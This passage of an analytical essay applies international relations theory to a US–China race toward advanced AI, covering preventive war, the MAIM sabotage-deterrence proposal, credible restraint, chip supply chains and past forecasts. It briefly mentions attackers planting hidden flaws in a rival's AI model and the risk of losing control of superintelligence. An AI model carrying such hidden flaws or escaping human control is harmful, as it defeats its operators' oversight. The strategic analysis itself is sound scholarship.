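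The United States again considered a preventive attack when China was building its first bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department analysts later argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would only delay the program. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather accept a Chinese test than make an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb the next month.

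This resembles the case in the model where the declining state's chance of winning falls only slightly. The intelligence for such an attack can also be poor. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the plants they considered most important might have missed the ones needed for the bomb.

States have been much more willing to attack the nuclear programs of weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian facilities in June 2025. This pattern fits the theory, since the attackers faced a low risk of devastating retaliation, but the attacks have a mixed record of stopping programs. Syria did not rebuild, while Iraq began a larger, secret program that ended only after the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that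 followed. After the 2025 attacks on Iran, American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years.

No state has started a war with a nuclear-armed great power to stop a power shift. The closest case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that governments might risk nuclear war over a decisive AI advantage. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But the crisis ended in a deal that eased the commitment problem, because the Soviet Union removed its missiles and the United States did not have to rely on a promise about how Moscow would use them. American planes could photograph the missile sites, and ships could carry the missiles away. Confirming that a country had given up an AI system would be much harder, since the country could keep a hidden copy.

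### Whether a rival would see the shift coming

A government won't start a preventive war over AI unless it expects AI to weaken it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. The researchers also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop an activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

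In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects China to watch American AI development closely and thinks American laboratories probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But he points out that knowing what a rival has built is much easier than predicting what the technology will do, and that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If AI developed suddenly, China might not react in time, and if it developed slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be a threat. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China enough time to react.

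Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter for Perry World House that leaders have to act on uncertain beliefs, and the two-period model can include this uncertainty. Suppose the declining state thinks AI might either cut its later chance of winning from 60% to 20% or leave it unchanged. If the cost of war is 0.5, the state fights when it thinks the chance of this shift is above 25%, so it could start a war over a shift it considers unlikely.

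Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that this kind of uncertainty is a reason to develop AI quickly and openly. She thinks the most dangerous time will be a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have and so assume the worst. Under her argument, governments would need to see test results, the scale of training and the amount of computing power, but would not have to publish their models. AGI might then make crises safer by helping each side to predict how the other would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

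Openness reduces private information but does not solve the commitment problem, and it can make war more or less likely. Suppose the declining state fights if it puts the chance of a shift above the 25% threshold, and its initial estimate is accurate. If that estimate is 15%, the state stays at peace unless it learns more. Perfect information would raise the chance of war from zero to 15%, because the state would fight whenever it learned that the shift was coming. If the initial estimate is 40%, the state would fight without further information, and perfect information would cut the chance of war from 100% to 40%.

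A fast change in power is a further problem for Kreps's proposal because it leaves the rising state less time to compensate its rival. Kreps also concedes that a government that discloses its progress could fall behind one that keeps its progress secret. Her proposal is strongest where leaders already fear the worst and the facts would reassure them.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

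Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states keep one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that would let one country dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the relationship between AI powers. The proposal avoids the commitment problem, because a state that can stop its rival's rise does not have to trust the rival's promises.

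Sabotage requires a harder decision than nuclear retaliation does. A state retaliates after it has been attacked, and a nuclear explosion leaves little doubt about that. Under MAIM, a state has to attack because of what it thinks a computer system will become. Delaney observes that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. He also gives a good reply, which is that NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet the risk still restrains Russian pilots. A state could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show which activities it would not tolerate.

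Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each, treating the United States as the country in the lead:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack, delaying American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

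Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same numbers give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These estimates are personal judgments that nobody can test yet, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs to estimate the chance of the second outcome too. Even if an attack made the United States back down 60% of the time, MAIM might be a poor policy, because its failures could lead to nuclear war.

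### Why racing may invite an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply that racing makes war more likely, though many supporters of a race want to avoid war. Supporters usually assume that the first country to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If China's government understands it, it has a strong reason to attack an American project before the project succeeds. China might accept a limited conflict, fought with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, as less dangerous than permanent American dominance.

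Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country could race without provoking a preventive attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would do, but that contradicts the argument for racing. The country might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and the country might lose. A comfortable lead, which supporters of a race want, gives rivals the strongest reason to attack.

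This is a strong objection to anyone who expects both a decisive advantage and a peaceful race, but it has less force against someone who expects AI to bring a modest advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept their opponents' assumptions only for the sake of argument. For a preventive war to start, rivals would also have to believe that an attack could work. A government convinced that an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war might do nothing, even if it expected to be dominated.

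Researchers also disagree about whether rivals could agree to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. When the game is played once, both sides sabotage each other, although their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is sure the other will too. They think even the winner of a race might regret it, because the race could end in a loss of control over superintelligence or in tyranny at home.

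The two games require different agreements. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so inspections that show compliance may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties that outweighed the gains. Governments confident that they could control superintelligence would be closer to Root's prisoner's dilemma, and those that feared losing control of it would be closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

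### Whether an attack could stop the shift

The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Each would also probably lack intelligence about the other's progress that was reliable enough to justify starting a war.

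Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in relatively few places, which makes it easier to sabotage. An attacker could also plant hidden flaws in a model, or claim to have done so, and leave its rival afraid to use the model in its armed forces. But a determined country might move its work to hardened underground sites or spread training across many data centers. China might then be able to interrupt one training run but not end the American program.

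Even a temporary delay could be more useful against an AI program than it was against nuclear programs. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Iraq could still resume work and get a bomb later. In an AI race, a country six months behind could catch up by delaying the leader six months while continuing its own work, which would remove the advantage it feared without destroying anything permanently. However, the leader would have the same reason to sabotage the follower, and might do more damage.

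In the two-period model, whether the declining state should attack depends on both the chance of success and the risk of escalation. Suppose that stopping the rival's AI would keep the state's later chance of winning at 60% instead of letting it fall to 20%. Its future bargaining position would be worth 1.9 instead of 0.3, a gain of 1.6, so an attack with a 50% chance of success would have an expected gain of 0.8. Suppose also that the attack could start a nuclear war, with a loss of 10. A 10% risk of war would mean an expected loss of 1, so the state should not attack, but at a 5% risk the expected loss would be only 0.5 and it should. A government could easily misjudge such a risk by five percentage points.

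Attacks are harder to deter when the attacker has little to lose. Mueller notes that a low chance of success does little to discourage them. In the same example, a cyberattack with a 10% chance of success would still be worth 0.16. If the attacker could hide its role, its rival could not credibly threaten to punish it. Mueller expects that attacks small enough to hide might also do less damage, so the most likely attacks may also change the balance of power least.

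China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests it might let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and try to use them better, in which case destroying the companies' laboratories would hurt China. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. Taiwan complicates this because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Once the two countries were fighting, attacks on AI facilities would seem less extreme.

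### Whether a promise of restraint could be believed

A rising state could try to solve the commitment problem by showing that it would not use its future strength against its rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this if it expected to get powerful AI well before others. They consider a limited promise under which the United States would not threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could do so easily, but could keep any other advantages AI brought.

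Diplomatic promises usually gain credibility because breaking them would harm the government that made them, for example by damaging its reputation. Patell and Guest see two reasons why this may not reassure China. First, the harm has to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise, and a state that dominated all others might not care about its reputation. Second, the state's intentions could change, because new leaders might take office or the old ones might come to enjoy their power. China might therefore doubt even a completely sincere promise.

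In the two-period model, when q is 20% and c is 0.5, the declining state needs a credible promise of at least 1.5 later, but the rising state will then have an incentive to give it only 0.3. The penalty for breaking the promise would therefore have to be at least 1.2, or at least 7.6 if AI made the future worth 20 instead of 4. Money or reputation that a government puts at risk today is therefore less effective at making its promise credible when the expected AI boom is larger.

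Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to break its promise. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Hardware could prevent AI from gaining certain capabilities, and new rules could limit who in the government could use it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. China would still need a way to check that American systems followed the rules and that the United States had no secret system without them. Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to such binding constraints.

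Restraint is easier if China is unsure about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 70% chance that it would then use it against China. The combined chance is 29%, above the 25% threshold in the earlier example. If American assurances lowered only the last estimate, from 70% to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 21% and China would keep the peace. Patell and Guest make the same point in general terms, and add that if China expected the advantage to be temporary, promises would need to hold only until it caught up.

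Assurances can also conflict with other ways of preventing an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The country would have less reason to attack if it could survive a rival's breakthrough, and rivals would gain less by attacking its data centers if these could survive sabotage. Supporters of MAIM want data centers to remain vulnerable, because states can't deter one another by threatening to sabotage projects that nobody can damage. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of what was going on inside.

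## Alliances, supply chains, firms and ideas

In the models of war discussed so far, two states face each other alone, and each controls everything on its territory. The contest between the United States and China also involves other states that could take sides, a chip supply chain that runs through several countries, and private companies that own the AI. Any of these could make a lead in AI worth more or less than a two-state forecast implies.

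### Whom other states would join

Structural realism explains states' behavior by the distribution of power among them, rather than by their leaders or forms of government. Kenneth Waltz, who founded it, argued that states balance against the strongest, either by building up their own forces or by allying with others. He wrote in 1979 that "secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side", because the stronger side threatens them.

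By this reasoning, a large American lead in AI would push other states toward China even if the United States behaved well. Waltz explains in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that weaker states worry about what a dominant state will do later, however restrained it is now. This is the commitment problem applied to alliances. Waltz also expected dominant states to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. But he admitted that his theory can't be used to predict when a balance will return, so it is little help with a forecast for 2030.

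Stephen Walt objected to the idea that states balance against power, since they often join the stronger side. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet most rich countries allied with the United States. The main Allies in the Second World War outspent Germany on defense by about 4.5 to 1. Walt concluded in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that states balance against threats. The threat a state poses depends on its power, its distance, its ability to attack, and what others think it intends. In one of his cases, Iran removed communist ministers from its cabinet in 1946 and moved against a Soviet-backed regime in the north, although the United States had promised little concrete help.

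If Walt is right, Japan and India would fear a Chinese lead in AI more than an American one, because China is close and has territorial disputes with both. AI could weaken the advantage the United States gets from distance, since a cyberattack arrives as quickly from across the Pacific as from next door. Forecasters have to measure perceived intentions in advance, as they do dissatisfaction in power transition theory, because otherwise the theory can explain any alliance afterwards.

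Realists also disagree about what the leader would do. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, defensive realists think states stop seeking power once they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists think they continue until they achieve something like hegemony. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues that only hegemony makes a state safe in a world without a higher authority. If he is right, an American promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because any great power with a decisive lead would use that lead. He also expects threatened states to try "buck-passing", or leaving another state to resist the leader.

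Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* that Waltz's theory is about the whole system and so can't predict which states will ally. They add leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance to the theory. When leaders think attack is easy, as in 1914, they follow their allies into war for fear of losing them. When they think defense is easy, as in the 1930s, they pass the buck, leaving other states to confront the threat. A widespread belief that AI favors attack could therefore turn a local war over Taiwan into a general one, even if the belief were false.

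### When a lead is too large to balance

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power can be durable and peaceful. If the leader is far enough ahead, other states would lose more than they gain by resisting it, so they have a reason to cooperate.

A hypothetical example shows how balancing could fail. The leader has a strength of 30, its main rival has 20, and five other states have 10 each. AI makes only the leader stronger. Each of the five states has an 80% chance of joining the rival, independently of the others.

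| Leader's strength | Allies the rival needs to match it | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | More than 99.9% |
| 45 | 3 | 94% |
| 60 | 4 | 74% |
| 70 | 5 | 33% |
| 90 | More than exist | 0% |

The other states' willingness to resist is the same in every row. In practice it would probably fall as well, because states don't want to join a coalition that is about to lose. Balancing could therefore collapse well before the leader became stronger than all the other states combined.

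*The Security Curve and International Politics* combines Waltz's view with Wohlforth's. As a state gains power, it first becomes safer, then less safe as others combine against it, and finally safer again once resistance is hopeless. Anyone who forecasts dominance through AI has to explain how the leader would get through the middle stage. Other states might not have time to combine against a very fast rise, but if they could see it coming, they would have a reason to combine early.

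The four views imply different behavior if one country gets well ahead in AI:

| View | The leader | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Takes on too much abroad | Arm or join the weaker side, at an unknown date |
| Walt, balance of threat | May or may not look aggressive | Join against whichever state seems more dangerous |
| Mearsheimer | Seeks dominance | Resist, but try to leave the cost to others |
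| Wohlforth | Limits rivalry among the others | Cooperate, because resisting costs too much |

In *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, Walt (2008) argues that when one state dominates, others are unlikely to form a military alliance against it unless it begins a major effort to expand. He expects them to use "soft balancing" instead, such as diplomacy that limits the leader's influence. Medium powers may ally with one another to depend on the leader less, and weak states may ally with the leader for help against their neighbors. His account fits the slow balancing against the United States after the Cold War better than Waltz's original claim does.

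Even if Wohlforth is right that nobody would challenge the leader, the world might not be peaceful. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, argues that having only one great power removes the risk of great-power war but encourages wars between the leader and weaker states, or among weaker states if the leader withdraws. He calculates that the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. He also distinguishes states that can deter the leader, including every nuclear power, from those that can't. The example above omits this distinction, but the leader could not dominate nuclear-armed states merely because other states stopped balancing against it.

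### Control of the chip supply chain

Other states also matter because they make things the leader needs. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks for finance, data and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has used the payment-messaging system SWIFT in both ways. After 2001 it searched SWIFT's data for terrorist financing, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

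Advanced AI chips pass through several such hubs:

1. Design: American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, using software from a handful of mostly American suppliers.
2. Lithography: A machine prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers need to print the finest patterns efficiently. Its light sources come from a subsidiary in California.
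3. Fabrication: TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.
4. Memory and packaging: South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does much of the work of joining memory and processor.

No country controls every step, but the United States can influence nearly all of them. It claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and in 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it later restricted fast memory too. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

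The United States has since relaxed its controls on finished chips. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision that summer. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule issued in January 2026 limited quantities, required outside testing and kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

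A forecaster who counts only American hubs would miss the bargaining power China gets from its own chokepoint. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. That October it announced a rule covering foreign products that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, similar to the American rule on foreign products. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

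China is also trying to depend less on American chips. In 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced a fairly advanced processor for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location, so the worry about being watched through a hub had some basis. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying some of the chips Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

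How long a chokepoint works depends on what it is meant to achieve. Suppose controls leave Chinese companies with 20 units of computing power instead of 100, while American companies have 200. If the Chinese supply doubles every year, it reaches 100 after about 2.3 years, and the controls have only delayed whatever China wanted to do with 100 units. But if the American supply also doubles every year, Chinese companies still have only a tenth as much. The same policy could preserve an American lead even after it stops keeping a particular capability from China.

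Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that the United States can keep its military dominance only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. Chip controls hinder that growth, because civilian industries need the same chips as the military. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American and Chinese attempts to weaponize interdependence have had only limited success so far.

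### Expectations of future trade

Liberal theorists hold that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it, while realists warn that a state dependent on imports may fight to secure them. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that both can be right, because a dependent state's behavior is shaped much more by the trade it expects in the future than by its current volume of trade. Such a state stays peaceful if it expects trade to continue, and becomes dangerous if it expects a rival to cut off that trade.

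Suppose a country would gain 100 from trade over the next decade, lose 50 if trade were cut off, because its factories rely on imports, and lose 20 if it went to war. If p is the chance of a cutoff, the expected value of peace is 100(1 − p) − 50p, or 100 − 150p. When p is above 80%, this is worse than the loss of 20 from war, so the country prefers war even if trade is booming today. A country that had never traded would lose nothing from a cutoff, so it would not have this reason to fight.

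Japan in 1941 is the best-known case of the kind Copeland describes. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. But other explanations also fit, since the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japan's expansion.

An army that captures an oil field can pump the oil, but China couldn't replace lost chip imports by conquering Taiwan. TSMC's factories need constant supplies, software and repairs from companies in countries that would probably stop cooperating. However, Chinese companies have already lost access to TSMC for advanced AI chips, so China now has less to lose if a war destroys the factories, and the United States has more. The protection that chips are supposed to give Taiwan is therefore weaker than if China could buy them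 freely.

Copeland's theory also helps explain why allowing H200 sales may do little to reassure China. Washington can withdraw a license, as it did with the H20, so more trade today doesn't necessarily change how much trade Beijing expects five years from now. If Beijing doubts the supply will last, it is reasonable for it to discourage purchases, though it could also be doing so to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition.

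### Companies that disagree with their governments

Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticizes structural realists for treating each state as a single decision-maker and ignoring what happens inside it. This assumption was never exactly true, but it was easier to defend for nuclear weapons, which governments built and owned, than for AI.

Nvidia has openly opposed its own government's chip controls. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and argued that they helped Chinese competitors. The H20 and H200 decisions moved policy toward what Nvidia wanted. Lobbying may not have caused them, since the administration also wanted revenue and a trade deal. But an analyst who assumed that Washington would do whatever slowed China most would have got both decisions wrong.

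Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed more directly. Anthropic had a contract to supply AI to the military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the technology for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related measure.

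The department could risk this dispute partly because it had alternatives, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Trump's order. When several companies have similar systems, the government loses little if one refuses. If one company were far ahead, as in forecasts of a runaway lead, its refusal could deny the government the most powerful technology in the world, and the government would have the strongest reason to take control of the company. A forecast of decisive advantage therefore depends more on relations between the state and one company than a forecast of gradual change does.

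Governments and developers have also disagreed about speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Trump dismissed the need for new restraints, saying that a smart president was enough. Chinese companies have less room to disagree in public, but their interests also differ from their government's. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The order would have been unnecessary if the companies hadn't wanted the chip.

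He and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually give companies and wealthy individuals enough authority to change what kinds of actors run world politics. They call this a "systems transition" and consider it distant. The disputes so far support their caution, since states still decide who may buy chips and can threaten a company with severe penalties. The disputes also show that a government can't automatically use its country's best AI for whatever it wants.

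### Whether talk of a race creates one

Constructivists argue that states' interests and fears depend partly on shared ideas. Alexander Wendt, for example, observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry Americans more than five hundred British ones because Americans regard Britain as a friend. On this view, leaders who keep describing AI development as a race may persuade each other to race.

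In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if politicians see regulation as a gift to China, though some of those who promote the story may still believe it.

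Talk of a race can help cause one in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose that holding back is worth 10 to a country if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 6 either way. The country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below 40%. If speeches and articles raise its estimate from 30% to 50%, it will race. Its rival will see this and do the same, and both will end up with 6 instead of 10. In a prisoner's dilemma both would race anyway, so the talk would make no difference.

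Realists reply that the rivalry came before the talk of a race. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* notes that states have always competed over technology, and compete especially intensely when they are already struggling for supremacy. On this view, American officials talk about a race because China is the only country that could overtake the United States, and they would compete over AI whatever they called it. Other governments also talk this way. Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a 2017 Chinese government plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

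The dates support the realists on rivalry in general, since China published its plan and the United States restricted chip exports before the commission called for an AGI program. But they don't show that rivalry had to become a race to superintelligence, and the constructivist argument is more convincing on that question. China's 2017 plan was mostly about industry, research and government services, which a country can pursue for decades without fearing that its rival will win everything by arriving first. China's public silence is only weak evidence, though, because a government secretly building superintelligence would also say little about it.

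### The case for peaceful change

He and colleagues think power can shift between the United States and China without a major war because nuclear weapons deter a direct attack and modern military technology makes quick victories unlikely. They also argue that middle powers increasingly avoid binding military alliances with either side, so a local conflict is less likely to draw in everyone else, and that the spread of important technologies makes it hard for one country to keep a monopoly on them.

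He and colleagues describe three ways this could work. They think the most realistic is peaceful coexistence, in which states respect one another's territory and stay out of one another's internal affairs without having to agree on much else. In a more ambitious arrangement, changing groups of great and regional powers would manage particular problems together. In the least likely, states would share authority with companies, experts and campaign groups. Sanctions, sabotage and serious crises could still occur under peaceful coexistence, and He and colleagues don't rule out a regional war over Taiwan.

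The end of the Cold War is the main precedent for a huge but peaceful shift in power. The Soviet Union collapsed and the United States became the only great power without the two countries going to war. But Soviet leaders chose not to fight for their position, and nobody can be sure that Chinese or American leaders would make the same choice.

As He and colleagues accept, AI could also undermine the argument directly if it gave one country alone an offensive capability that nobody could stop. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. American chip controls are meant to slow that spread, so the better they work, the weaker this reason for expecting peace becomes.

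## How past forecasts turned out

Very few scholars of international relations predicted the end of the Cold War, but some forecasts drawn from the field's theories came true. Publishing a prediction tests a theory harder than explaining a past war does, because nobody can adjust the prediction to fit a result they don't yet know. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, called predictions of events about to unfold the best tests of social science theories, and made several of his own.

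Some forecasts escape the test, either because their condition never comes about or because they have no deadline and can always come true later.

### The end of the Cold War

In his 1992 article *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis concluded that none of the three groups of researchers he examined had come close to anticipating how the Cold War would end. The first group looked for statistical patterns in states' behavior, the second started from the distribution of power, and the third studied long historical trends. According to LSE's *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, Gaddis blamed a deterministic idea of social science that left no room for unpredictability, even as the natural sciences were coming to accept it.

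Other scholars put less blame on the theories for the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War. Ted Hopf replied that the habits of the discipline, which kept scholars from asking the right questions, mattered more. Michael Cox thought the information was worse than the theory. *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* likewise focuses on the Western specialists who studied the Soviet system rather than on realism. If poor information was the problem, even a good theory of world politics would have failed, because its users had a false picture of one of the two great powers.

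Stephanson points out in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis's book *The Long Peace* celebrated the stability of the Cold War just as it was ending. In *How the Cold War Might End* (1992), Gaddis reviewed one of his own mistaken forecasts and advised historians who make predictions to track how those predictions turn out.

J. David Singer, who founded the Correlates of War project, answered Gaddis in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*. He agreed that most Western analysts had done badly, and thought their incentives explained much of the failure. Security scholars who accepted the official view of the Soviet Union got consulting fees, secret clearances and access to policymakers. Singer also admitted to a prejudice of his own, having turned down a 1985 conference in Geneva on Russia after the Soviet Union because he distrusted its sponsors. He later decided that the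 conference had been serious work and that he owed the organizers an apology.

Singer also published a forecast in a 1986 article, "Missiles of October, 1988". In his scenario, a quarrel over a downed aircraft leads the United States to fire a nuclear missile at East Germany. The Soviet Union publicizes the attack instead of retaliating, American voters vote the administration out, and the rivalry quickly winds down. Singer notes that he got the year right. Nothing else in the scenario happened, so scoring only the date would wrongly count the forecast as a success.

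Some forecasters came closer. In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, published in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that a war with China would break up the country. It broke up in 1991 without such a war. In the 1980s, the sociologist Randall Collins forecast that the Soviet empire would break up over the following decades because it had enemies on several sides and commitments far from its core. He was right about the breakup and part of its cause, but it happened sooner and faster than he expected.

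In 1947, the diplomat George Kennan predicted in print that Soviet power would eventually break up or mellow if the West contained the Soviet Union firmly and patiently. Both happened, but it took more than forty years, and Kennan had suggested that ten to fifteen years of containment might be enough.

### Europe without the superpowers

In a 1990 article, Mearsheimer examined what would happen if the Cold War ended completely, with Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, American and British forces leaving Germany, and both alliances dissolving. Europe would then have about five major powers instead of two superpowers facing each other with large nuclear arsenals. He expected the risk of major crises and war to rise markedly. To reduce it, he recommended that the United States help Germany get a secure nuclear deterrent and keep some of its own forces in Europe.

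The condition was never met, because the United States kept troops in Europe. NATO grew from 16 members to 32. In his lecture *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today*, Mearsheimer (2010) said he had predicted that the Americans would leave, but they had stayed. He argued that nobody could settle the dispute until they left, since their presence might be what was keeping the peace.

That is a reasonable defense of his theory of war. But the forecast was still a poor guide to Europe in 2010, because most of the uncertainty was about whether its condition would be met. He acknowledged in a footnote to the 1990 article that a partial American withdrawal was also quite likely, but he didn't examine that case. He also wrongly expected a united Germany to reject NATO before long.

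A more optimistic forecast from the same period fits the facts equally well. In *Primed for Peace*, Van Evera thought that Europe was unlikely to return to its old wars, mainly because the militarism and extreme nationalism behind them had faded. France and Germany have stayed at peace, as he expected, but with American troops nearby, so we can't tell from their peace which of the two scholars had the better theory.

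Mearsheimer did better on Ukraine. In 1993 he argued that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, because it couldn't deter Russia without them and no other country would give it a meaningful security guarantee. Ukraine gave the weapons up. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Samuel Huntington, who expected future conflicts to be between civilizations, argued in 1993 that violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely because both were Slavic and mostly Orthodox. The two theories made opposite predictions about the same pair of states, which rarely happens, and the realist one was right. The invasion doesn't show whether Ukrainian nuclear weapons would have prevented the war.

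### New great powers to balance the United States

In 1993 Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne forecast that other states would soon rise to balance the United States. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz named Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state as the likely new great powers, though he allowed that the United States would lead for some years. Layne expected a return to several great powers between 2000 and 2010.

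By Lind's count, only China had become a great power three decades later. Layne conceded in 2006 that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong" and gave three reasons:

- Second-rank powers felt pressure to side with the United States as well as to balance against it.
- Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that held them back.
- Balancing against a state that already dominates is harder than stopping one that is still rising.

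Layne still defended the reasoning behind the prediction and thought China's rise might gradually be fulfilling it. But two of his three reasons could have been part of the forecast in 1993, when Russia's economy was already collapsing and Germany was absorbing the former East Germany. A theory about the distribution of power gives an analyst no reason to examine these conditions, but a forecast for a particular decade depends on them.

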